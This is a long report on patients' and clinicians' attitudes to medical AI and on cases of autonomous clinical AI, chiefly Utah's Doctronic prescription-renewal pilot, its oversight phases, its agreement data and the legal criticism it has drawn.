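People will also accept a machine that is better than a human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined three of the experiments, which dealt with skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants compared two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the second provider. Average scores ranged from 4.64 to 5.25 when the second provider was a slightly more accurate AI, and from 5.48 to 5.97 when the AI was much more accurate. Participants therefore preferred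 the more accurate AI to the less accurate human, although they favoured a more accurate human even more strongly.

In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020), Longoni and colleagues say they had claimed only that people resist medical AI when all else is equal, so the two sides hardly disagree. Patients seem to want a machine to be somewhat more accurate than a doctor before they accept it, and they may be reluctant to accept a hospital's agent that is only as accurate as its doctors.

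Attention from staff can also make AI more acceptable. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked Americans to choose between a human doctor and a clinic that used AI to diagnose patients. After responses were weighted to match the US population, 52.9% chose the doctor. Telling people that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists raised the odds of choosing it by 48%. Telling them that the clinic's staff would listen carefully to their values and goals in a 45-minute interview raised the odds by 27%.

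*Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare*, a survey of two representative European samples during the COVID-19 pandemic, did not confirm that people are put off by "uniqueness neglect", the worry that AI will overlook what is unique about them. About one in ten respondents would have used an AI physician instead of a human one. Those who believed that human doctors overlook what is unique about a patient were more likely to do so, perhaps because they had less personal attention to lose.

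Whether an agent neglects what is unique about a patient depends largely on its design. The clinic's rule for renewing lisinopril didn't cover salt substitutes, which a sensible doctor would ask about. An agent could ask about them too, if its designers had thought to include the question. Uniform rules can also protect patients, because they apply equally to the ones a doctor finds tiresome. But designers can't foresee every patient's circumstances, and a patient whose circumstances they missed needs someone who can make an exception for her.

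### Losing contact with a person

Participants in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care*, a qualitative study of patients' views, considered people irreplaceable for personal conversation, emotional support and vital decisions. They thought losing human contact could make patients lonely.

Experts have similar worries. For *Artificial Intelligence in Patient-Centered Care and Macro-, Meso-, and Micro-Level Determinants*, Horvath and Lorincz (2026) interviewed 20 Hungary-based doctors, managers, researchers, lawyers and consultants in July and August 2025. One participant said that patients at private clinics are dissatisfied if the doctor spends little time with them, even when the treatment works. Another thought that a doctor's personal diagnosis often has the same effect on patients as seeing a psychologist.

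However, patients already get little of a doctor's time. Sinsky and colleagues (2016), in *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice*, observed 57 American physicians and found that they spent 27% of their office day face to face with patients and 49% on records and desk work. An agent that took over some of the desk work could give patients more human contact.

Many clinicians say generative AI is already making it possible to spend more time on patient care. Wolters Kluwer, which sells medical reference tools such as UpToDate, commissioned the polling firm Ipsos to survey 355 doctors and nurses in the United States in March 2026. The *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) reports that 61% of them said AI was having this effect, while 23% said it was not. The survey recorded clinicians' impressions and did not measure their time. It is also weak evidence about agents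 that act alone, because the clinicians mostly used AI to summarise research, check drugs and draft documents.

For some routine requests, an agent would replace a wait rather than a conversation with a person. Salesforce's *The health consumer mandate in the age of agentic AI* (2026) surveyed 3,200 members of online panels, 400 in each of eight countries, in March and April 2026. Of these, 66% said they had run out of medication while waiting for a refill. Salesforce sells AI agents to healthcare organisations, so it profits if people find the present system frustrating, but the complaint is plausible.

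### Whether a machine can sound more caring

People who compare written messages from clinicians and chatbots often find the chatbots' more empathetic. In the best-known study, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 health questions that a doctor had answered on Reddit. Health professionals, who did not know who had written which answer, preferred the chatbot's in 79% of comparisons. They rated 45% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'.

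The doctors were volunteers writing on a public forum, and their answers averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for the chatbot's. The people who rated the answers had not asked the questions. The study shows that software can write kind messages, but it is a poor guide to how those messages would compare with ones from a patient's own doctor.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only its stated source. Participants considered the advice less empathetic and less reliable when they thought it came from AI, even if a doctor had supposedly worked with it.

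Cavalier and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, found that more than 1,400 respondents from a hospital system's own patient panel slightly preferred AI-drafted replies to replies written by staff. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered their satisfaction slightly, but most were still satisfied.

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes earlier experiments as inconsistent on whether patients think less of doctors who tell them they use AI. In some experiments, people trusted a doctor who used AI as much as one who didn't, but in others they saw the doctor who used AI as less competent, empathetic or trustworthy.

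A good relationship with a doctor could make a patient either more or less willing to accept AI. The men in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* had been treated well by hospital staff before, and their trust in the staff seemed to extend to the tools the staff used. Adults in a Saudi survey, *Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Health-Related Decision-Making*, trusted AI less if they had a better relationship with their doctor. This may be because the cancer patients thought of AI as a tool for their doctors, while the Saudi respondents thought of it as a substitute for them.

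### Losing a say in the decision

Most survey respondents have thought little about medical AI. Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues (2026), in *Community perspectives on health AI*, gave participants time to learn about it first. In 2024 they held five online sessions with a total of 159 people in Michigan. Each session lasted five and a half hours and included expert talks, questions and small-group discussions. The researchers recorded 25 groups discussing their hopes and concerns, and closely analysed ten of the transcripts.

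Participants hoped AI would speed up diagnosis, shorten waits and make up for doctors' tiredness. But they wanted it to assist clinicians, not replace them, and wanted patients and clinicians to make the final decisions. One said the patient or their representative should always have the final say.

These opinions are better informed than those from a quick poll, and the researchers deliberately recruited from communities that research often leaves out. However, the sample is not representative. Of the participants, 47% worked in healthcare, and some of them may have been defending their own role. The paper reports themes rather than vote counts, so it is unclear how many people would have rejected an agent for a task as small as a refill.

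Wanting the patient to decide is different from wanting a doctor to decide. Requiring a doctor's sign-off gives the patient no say if the doctor approves a new drug without asking her. An agent at A3 could explain the options to her and act only once she agrees. Patients lose their say when nobody tells them they have a choice, as with the Tanzanian patients whose X-rays are read by software without their knowledge.

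However, many patients do want a doctor to decide. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch et al., 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. About 58% viewed AI in healthcare favourably overall, but 73% preferred physicians to lead decisions. Patients in poor health tended to be less positive about AI, which matters because hospitals make the most decisions about them.

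An experiment from China helps to distinguish wanting a doctor's judgement from wanting a doctor's company. In *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?*, Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked 2,790 people to imagine seeing a family doctor with 15 years' experience about a persistent headache. The doctor was present in every version, and only the role of AI varied. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to continue being treated by this doctor. The average was 5.94 when the doctor used no AI.

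| How the doctor used AI | General-purpose AI | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| To organise records or highlight abnormal results | 5.24 | 5.58 |
| For suggestions, which the doctor then checked | 5.19 | 5.38 |
| For a plan, which the doctor followed completely | 4.16 | 4.66 |

Willingness fell most when the doctor handed the decision to AI, even though the patient was still seeing a person. It also fell when AI only helped with records, so some participants apparently disliked any use of it. Participants may have doubted the competence of a doctor who follows software without question, rather than feeling dehumanised. They were well educated, had an average age of about 30, and recruited one another. Even so, the result is awkward for hospitals that rely on doctors to sign off an agent's proposals, because a doctor who approves them without checking is much like the one participants liked least.

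### What patients accept, task by task

In a survey, Wolters Kluwer asked patients how comfortable they were with AI doing various tasks "completely on its own", which is close to asking about delegation.

| Task for AI on its own | All patients | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling appointments | 79% | 84% | 74% |
| Taking notes | 73% | 78% | 69% |
| Writing to insurers for prior authorisation | 71% | 78% | 64% |
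| Renewing or prescribing medication | 69% | 76% | 62% |
| Answering patients' emails | 63% | 76% | 50% |
| Interpreting X-rays and other images | 59% | 71% | 47% |
| Deciding on insurance coverage | 57% | 68% | 47% |
| Prescribing for a new diagnosis | 52% | 63% | 41% |
| Analysing test results and ordering treatment | 52% | 62% | 42% |
| Making a diagnosis and recommending treatment | 48% | 61% | 36% |

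Wolters Kluwer labels these people "totally comfortable", which could mean that they chose the strongest answer or that the company combined several answers. With 254 patients, each overall figure could be six percentage points too high or too low. The 25-point gap between men and women on diagnosis is still too wide to be due to chance.

Nearly half of these patients would be comfortable with AI diagnosing them on its own, so patients' attitudes cannot fully explain why hospitals almost never allow it. Patients also distinguish between clinical tasks. They are about as comfortable with AI renewing a prescription as with it writing to an insurer, whereas most hospitals' limits on AI allow one of those tasks but not the other.

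Patients want to be able to reach a person. In Salesforce's survey, 90% called an "escalate to human" option essential for trusting AI with medical support, and 90% expected evidence of human oversight. Fierce Healthcare's *Patients prefer healthcare providers' AI agents to public chatbots* adds that 91% wanted patients to have the right to opt out of AI-driven clinical recommendations.

These figures probably overstate how strongly people feel. For administrative support, 89% called the option to reach a human essential, so respondents barely distinguished a billing question from a medical one. People can easily call a safeguard essential when the question involves no cost or delay. When Salesforce mentioned avoiding a wait, 49% preferred an agent to a human for logistical tasks such as refills and rescheduling, provided they could still reach a person, and 46% did not.

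A hospital could offer patients access to a person at A3 by letting them refuse the agent beforehand or ask for a human after it has acted. Neither option requires a clinician to approve every case. But an opt-out is of little use if patients who choose it have to wait six weeks.

### Staff as attendants of a machine

Agents could also change the daily work of doctors and nurses. The experts in Horvath and Lorincz's study thought that doctors might lose status, morale and satisfaction as software took over work that used to need their judgement. *Health Care Professionals' Concerns About Medical AI and Psychological Barriers*, a review of 32 studies, identifies scepticism, reluctance, anxiety, resistance and fear among staff. It attributes part of this to "technostress", the strain of struggling to master new technology. Staff have other reasons for unease, including the risks of losing skills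 and of being blamed for decisions they no longer make.

Requiring doctors to sign off on an agent's decisions can make this problem worse. A doctor who spends the afternoon approving an agent's prescription refills is more of a machine attendant than one who never sees them. Letting the agent handle refills alone would free her from that work, but it might leave her with only the cases the agent could not handle and the patients it had frustrated. Her days would then be harder unless she had more time for each one.

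### Autonomy, budgets and design

Horvath and Lorincz identified 20 factors, at three levels, that influence whether AI makes care more or less human. Eight concern the health system, such as regulation and how a country pays for care. Five concern the organisation, including its leadership and IT. Seven concern the encounter between clinician and patient, including trust and the clinician's capacity for empathy. Most can work in either direction. The quality of the IT, for example, can affect whether a doctor looks at the patient or at the screen.

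Several participants blamed cost-cutting for much of the danger. Health systems often buy AI to save money, and managers who want more patients per hour may then shorten consultations. This is plausible, but the study cannot show how often it happens, because it relies on the expectations of experts, some of whom had never used medical AI.

If a clinic let an AI agent renew prescriptions without a doctor's sign-off and saved 2,000 hours of doctors' time a year, it could use those hours for 6,000 extra 20-minute appointments, or it could employ fewer doctors. Patients would see much more of their doctors in the first case, although the agent would have the same authority in both. Any loss of contact would therefore result from the clinic's decision about its budget.

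Letting AI agents make decisions without a doctor's sign-off can contribute to the loss of human contact, because it makes it easier for a clinic to cut its doctors. But requiring sign-off is a poor way to protect that contact, since the doctor approves decisions at a screen without meeting the patient.

Overlooking a patient's circumstances is mostly a design fault, and staff become attendants largely because of how hospitals organise review. At A3, however, no budget or redesign can satisfy the wish for a human to make the decision. The Chinese experiment and the survey of hospital patients suggest that this wish is common, though the Wolters Kluwer figures suggest that it is much weaker for a renewal than for a diagnosis.

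### What a correct and courteous agent leaves out

Suppose an agent handles the lisinopril request perfectly. It asks about salt substitutes, explains the potassium result in plain words, renews the drug for a month and wishes the patient well. She has received the right treatment and courteous replies, but no person has thought about her.

When a doctor writes that he is sorry about a patient's diagnosis, his message is evidence that a busy person stopped to think about her, but the same message from an agent is not, assuming that current software feels no concern for anyone. So it was reasonable for people to find identical words less empathetic when they believed AI had written them. A hospital could keep its ratings up by hiding that AI wrote its messages, but this would mislead patients about whether anyone had thought of them. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 64% of respondents said clear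 labelling of AI would help.

Doctors can also fail to give patients their attention. A doctor who approves his fortieth request without reading it has given the patient no more attention than the AI agent did, even though his name is on the prescription.

How much this matters depends on the kind of care. Few people want sympathy when they renew a prescription, and most care more about getting their tablets on time. One of the Michigan participants understandably wanted human empathy when a doctor delivers bad news. A patient deciding whether to have another round of chemotherapy may also want to talk to someone who knows what it is like to fear dying.

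The person who gives her that attention doesn't have to be the one who chooses the treatment. In Robertson and colleagues' experiment, staff who listened made people more willing to let AI diagnose them. A hospital could let an agent work out a dose while a nurse sits with the patient. This would not satisfy someone who wants a person to consider the decision and take responsibility for it, as many of the Chinese participants apparently did.

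Clinicians also learn about patients' lives through small, routine contacts. A doctor who calls about a refill may hear that the patient's husband has died, and the patient may have no other reason to speak to the clinic that year. If agents take over all the routine requests, a clinic that values such conversations will have to set aside time for them.

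## Cases in which a machine was given the decision

A few machines already act on patients without a clinician approving each decision. These cases test the reasons for reluctance better than surveys do, because in each one somebody had to settle how accurate the machine must be, who would be liable for its mistakes and what would happen when it failed. The machines in use longest each do a single task and do not use language models. The systems in Utah's prescription experiments are closer to the agents that hospitals are now considering.

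### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many miss them. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. An assistant in a family practice photographs both eyes. The software then refers the patient to an eye specialist, advises another test in 12 months, or rejects the photographs as too poor to judge.

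Abràmoff and colleagues reported the trial behind the authorisation in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of the eye disease at ten American primary care sites. An independent reading centre judged the same patients from more detailed photographs and scans. The software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest. Both results beat the targets set before the trial, which were 85% and 82.5%.

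In the trial, 23.8% of patients had more than mild disease. Among 1,000 similar patients, the software would detect about 208 of the 238 who had it and miss 30. It would also refer about 71 people for an eye examination they did not need. The missed patients should have another test a year later. The disease usually progresses slowly, but a few people could lose some sight in the meantime.

Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, so the independence of the reading centre is important. The company accepts liability for the software's diagnoses when a clinic uses the software as directed, and it carries malpractice insurance. American clinics have had a billing code for this kind of test since 2021, and Medicare has had a national payment rate for it since 2022.

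One clear advantage of letting the software decide is that the patient gets a result before leaving the clinic. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, published by Wolf and colleagues in 2024, everyone offered the autonomous test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. Patients must have the examination to benefit from it, although having it does not guarantee that their sight will be saved.

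Few clinics seem to have adopted the device, despite its good trial results, federal authorisation, an insurer willing to pay and a developer that accepts responsibility for its mistakes. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023) found 15,097 claims for AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease in a large database running to mid-2023. The database does not cover everyone, and use has probably grown since, but the number is small given that about 38 million Americans have diabetes. A practice still has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and fit the photographs into a short visit, all for a modest fee. These practical demands may account for some of what looks like reluctance to trust machines.

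### Automated insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin all day, and the right amount keeps changing. An automated system links a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. About every five minutes, an algorithm predicts the patient's glucose level and raises, lowers or suspends the flow of insulin. The FDA approved the first such system in 2016. A clinician prescribes the device and chooses its settings, and in most systems the patient still has to tell the device about meals.

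Brown and colleagues tested an automated insulin delivery system in a six-month trial of 168 people, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. The share of time that patients using it spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%. In the comparison group, who had a sensor and a pump but no automation of this kind, it stayed at 59%.

The algorithm makes an insulin dosing decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, which is more than any doctor could approve. These systems therefore work at A3, and arguably have some features of A4, because they keep adjusting treatment as the patient's condition changes. The task is also dangerous, since too much insulin can kill a person overnight.

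Regulators, doctors and patients accept the risk of automated insulin dosing largely because mistakes show up quickly. If glucose falls too fast, the sensor detects it within minutes, the pump stops delivering insulin and an alarm wakes the patient, who can eat something and take over. An agent that renews a blood thinner prescription may receive no sign of a mistake until the patient bleeds, and perhaps not even then. Hospitals often sort tasks by how much harm a mistake could do, but insulin dosing suggests that how quickly the mistake can be corrected matters about as much.

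### A prescription that a physician can veto

After a blood stem cell transplant, the donor's immune cells may attack the patient's body, a complication called graft-versus-host disease. In the daGOAT trial, published in 2025, an algorithm decided which patients should receive a drug to prevent the severe form, though physicians could veto its prescriptions.

With a veto, the patient gets the drug unless a doctor says no, whereas sign-off requires a doctor to approve it first. If the doctor is attentive, the prescriptions are the same either way. If the doctor is busy, sign-off delays treatment, while a veto lets the algorithm's mistakes through. A prescription subject only to a veto is therefore at A3 on Liu and Liu's scale.

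A physician veto suits a transplant ward better than a refill service. Ward staff already know each patient and test their blood often, so they have a reason to look at each case and a good chance of noticing problems. This oversight also means that good results cannot be credited to the algorithm alone, because the physicians may have rejected its worst prescriptions.

### How Utah let software renew prescriptions

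In 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run a regulatory sandbox, in which the state suspends chosen rules so that a company can test a service under supervision. Doctronic, a New York start-up that already ran a free health chatbot and sold video visits with doctors for $39, asked to renew prescriptions through the sandbox.

The contract appears as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), although the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. The state announced the programme more than ten weeks later, on 6 January 2026, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Accounts of the starting date differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*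 (2026) puts the launch in December, but many later reports use the date of the announcement.

Under the contract, a renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.
3. It asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests she was due to have.
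4. If everything fits its guidelines, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it escalates to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The software may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. It may still renew a broad list of 190 to 192 drugs (published counts differ), including antihistamines and vitamins, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

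Lisinopril and diltiazem are also on the list. The hypothetical patient with a potassium of 5.3 could truthfully tell Doctronic that she had her blood test three weeks ago and still not know the result. The woman with the weak heart might do better than she did with her hospital's agent, because Doctronic would ask about recent illnesses and she might mention the scan. If she did not mention it, the software could not take the cardiologist's letter into account.

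Doctronic's application also cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. The study covered new complaints, not renewals, so it was weak evidence for this service.

The plan was to reduce physician oversight in three phases. In phase one, a physician would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. Phase two would move the system from A2 to A3, because a physician would review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients only after it reached a pharmacy. In phase three, physicians would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

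### The licensing board's objection

The state's medical licensing board learned of the programme when the public did. Its members questioned Zach Boyd, the director of the AI office, at a meeting in March. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that he told them individual physicians could not opt out, because it was up to patients whether to use the service. Alan Smith, the board's chair, said he was afraid that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

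In a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. (AP dates the letter to March, probably confusing it with the meeting.) The board argued that each refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment can stay on outdated treatment for years.

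The state refused the next day. Its main stated reason, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), was that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The state also noted that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory.

The state's main reason is true but does not answer the board's objection. The board was worried about what would happen once physicians stopped reviewing renewals beforehand, and the contract was designed to reach that point. If this review made the programme safe, the state still had to explain to the board why phase two would be safe without it.

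The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued in May, argues that ordinary refills are often less careful than the board's letter implies, with a covering clinician working through a queue and paying limited attention to recent tests. It adds that emergency doctors often prescribe without the patient's full record. Both points are fair and fit what other studies have found about hurried sign-off. But an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and the memorandum acknowledges that relying on incomplete medication histories has led to discrepancies. It also concedes that precise national data on how carefully clinicians review refills are limited. Both sides need a comparison between Doctronic and an ordinary refill queue, but nobody has made one.

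Because of the dispute, the AI office now meets regularly with a working group from the board and has removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms in people with damaged hearts.

### What the five-month data mean

In May the state published results from the first five months. Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% too cautious. For every 1,000 cases, that comes to:

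| What the software did | What the physician thought | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalated | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalated | Considered it too cautious | 87 |

If the same software worked without prior review, all 720 recommended renewals would go to the pharmacy, including the 65 that a doctor would have held back. Doctors would be spared 720 reviews but would still have to handle 280 escalations.

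Doctronic prefers a higher figure. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. By that measure, the number of doubtful renewals per 1,000 cases falls from 65 to about 22. But the second review could only raise the approval rate, because no second physician checked the 655 renewals that the first had accepted. If second physicians had objected to 9% of those as well, that would have added 59 disputed renewals.

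A physician's disagreement with the AI does not necessarily mean that the AI's decision was dangerous. A physician who asks for a blood test may only be cautious, and doctors also disagree with one another. Utah state officials say in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. They describe the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild.

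The published data measure how often physicians agreed with the software, but not whether patients' blood pressure stayed controlled or whether they ended up in hospital. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the software had collected. If a patient forgot to mention an ulcer, the software and the physician would both approve her blood thinner, and the case would count as a success. Automation bias may also have raised the agreement rate, since the physicians were reviewing the AI's recommendations.

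An earlier status note, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, although the office thought the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic justifies the service by pointing to patients who go without medicine because renewing a prescription is too much trouble, so the most useful measure would be whether more of these patients now take their medicine.

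Doctronic may also come under pressure to send fewer cases to doctors. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Patients pay $4 for a renewal, which buys 96 seconds of a doctor's time at $150 an hour, so the service makes financial sense only if doctors see few of the cases. The state says it is in no hurry to reduce caution, which seems right for a new service.

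### Fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests

On 22 October 2026, KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. Patients made 2,317 refill requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's summary. That is less than 26%, which is hard to reconcile with a renewal rate of 72%. If the software had recommended renewal for 72% of all requests, it would have recommended about 1,670 renewals.

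The 72% and 26% figures probably count different things. The 72% may include only cases in which the software reached a decision, leaving out people who asked for a drug that is not on the list, failed the identity check or gave up halfway. The state could settle this by publishing how many requests dropped out at each step. Until it does, 26% is a better guide to how often a patient who asks for a refill gets one this way.

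Both physicians disagreed with the AI about safety concerns in thirteen of the reviewed renewals. Fewer than 600 renewals had been completed, so the rate was more than 2%, close to the 3% that neither physician accepted in the earlier data. Doctronic says it knows of no adverse events. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to check the company's figures.

Small numbers also limit what phase one can prove. If 250 renewals in a row cause no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That uncertainty hardly matters for acne cream or vitamin D, but it would be alarming for blood thinners.

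### Whether any renewal goes out unreviewed

Doctronic's service was designed to work at A3, but the available evidence suggests that it was still at A2 for most, and perhaps all, of its first year, although headlines have often described it as already working at A3. The pilot was in phase one in April, when the state answered the board. It was still in phase one in July, when AP reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and after seven months, when Fierce Healthcare interviewed its founders.

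Utah has since made phase two harder to reach. Originally, Doctronic could advance after 250 patients in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, once the service has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The change is sensible because the software can no longer gain authority over blood thinners through a long run of easy antihistamine renewals.

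The service had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, so at most two groups can have reached 250. Even those groups would need the office's approval before the service could send their renewals without prior review, and neither the state nor the company has announced an approval. The service may have started doing this for some renewals this autumn, but there is no good evidence that it has.

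The first 12-month term ended in October 2026. The office says the term does not renew automatically and that it must decide whether to continue it. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in mid-November.

Utah's pilot has shown hospitals that a state can authorise delegation and that a company can build a service for it. But the results so far are evidence about A2, because a physician could stop every prescription the software issued.

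### Mello's criticism of the contract

Michelle Mello, a professor of health law and policy at Stanford, reviewed the pilot in *JAMA Health Forum* in March and does not oppose it. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of her article, describes the staged review and automatic escalation as meaningful safeguards. The state has since listed her among its healthcare AI advisers.

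Her main criticism is that the contract is unclear about how far Doctronic is responsible when its errors injure patients. Courts have not decided whether such a company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", she says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

The contract's wording partly supports her. It makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring and running the service, requires the software to follow the state's rules for telehealth providers, with several exceptions, and leaves patients free to seek any remedy the law allows. But it does not specify when Doctronic must compensate a patient the software injures. It does require Doctronic to protect the AI office and the licensing division from claims arising from its work, so the state has limited its own financial risk more carefully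 than it has defined the patient's rights.

The AI office's FAQ says that every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician and that the licensing standards for those physicians have not changed. But in the Doctronic contract, the licensing division agrees not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor for relying on the AI if the doctor is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. A doctor's signature normally means that the division can discipline the doctor over the prescription. Unless the parties have since amended the clause, patients lose that protection, though they could still sue.

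Doctronic's terms of service may make suing harder. According to Nonalgorithmic, researchers reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August that the terms denied any doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The contract also excuses Doctronic from the usual duty to keep and provide each patient's medical record, which an injured patient's lawyer would want. The AI office says companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure themselves or carry malpractice cover for AI. Its slides for the board list changes to Doctronic's terms among the improvements to the pilot, so the state seems to have accepted part of the criticism.

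Mello also worries about scope creep, in which people approve one limited use of AI and soon find they have allowed far more than they intended. She considers most of the 190 drugs low risk, but within ten months of announcing Doctronic's pilot, Utah had authorised software to renew psychiatric drugs and to prescribe for new patients. The expansion may not have been a mistake, but Utah approved it before it had results from any renewal it had publicly confirmed was issued without human review.

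In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". He wants any AI to meet a common set of standards before it practises, as doctors must. Utah officials seem to be thinking along similar lines. One long-term model in their slides would combine evaluation by the FDA with a "digital residency" under state supervision.

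### The later pilots

Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, had to accept stricter terms than Doctronic. Its software must hand the case over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. It must also reach fixed rates of agreement with physicians, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

On 5 October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. August AI renews maintenance drugs for stable adults, much as Doctronic does, and also screens for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness serves women with pelvic floor problems such as urinary incontinence. According to Holland & Knight, its software assigns diagnosis codes from a questionnaire and then drafts a home exercise plan, which physical therapists review at first. A poor exercise plan is unlikely to do lasting damage in a week, but the questionnaire could miss a cause that needs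 a doctor.

The third, Nolla Health, goes furthest, because its software chooses a drug for a patient who has no prescription. The patient scans her face and gives her medical history. The software grades her acne, picks from eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. It cannot prescribe pills. HealthDay reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the licensing board before approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

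| Pilot | Review before sending | Review afterwards | Later checks | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 | 5% to 10% a month | No figure in the original contract |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Random monthly sample | Above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400, weekly | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, with no missed exclusions |

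Doctronic's agreement rates of 91% and 97% would both fail Legion's test. The companies may measure agreement differently, so this does not prove that Doctronic's software falls below the standard Legion's must meet. It does show how much it matters whether a state sets the pass mark before seeing the results, as happened in the eye-screening trial.

HealthDay mentions one physician reviewing each prescription in Nolla's first stage, while the AI office says that two must approve it independently. The AI office also requires companies running such pilots to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which the service returns to full physician review. This fallback is useful only if somebody notices the event and connects it with the prescription.

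The same announcement also included hospitals. According to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health have signed on, and Holland & Knight describe their agreements as covering future pilots. Neither is known to have delegated a clinical decision under its agreement yet. Intermountain already uses agents to triage IT tickets and reschedule appointments, and it now has a legal route to delegating clinical decisions to them.

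### Who took the risk

| Case | Scope | Reversing a mistake | Fallback | Liability | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | One disease | Usually possible at the next test | Eye specialist | Developer accepts it for correct use | Insurers, per test |
| Insulin dosing | One drug | Possible within minutes, but an overdose can kill | Alarms; the patient takes over | Manufacturer for defects | Mostly insurers |
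| daGOAT | One preventive drug | Depends on how soon staff notice | Physician's veto | Mainly the hospital and its physicians | Part of a trial |
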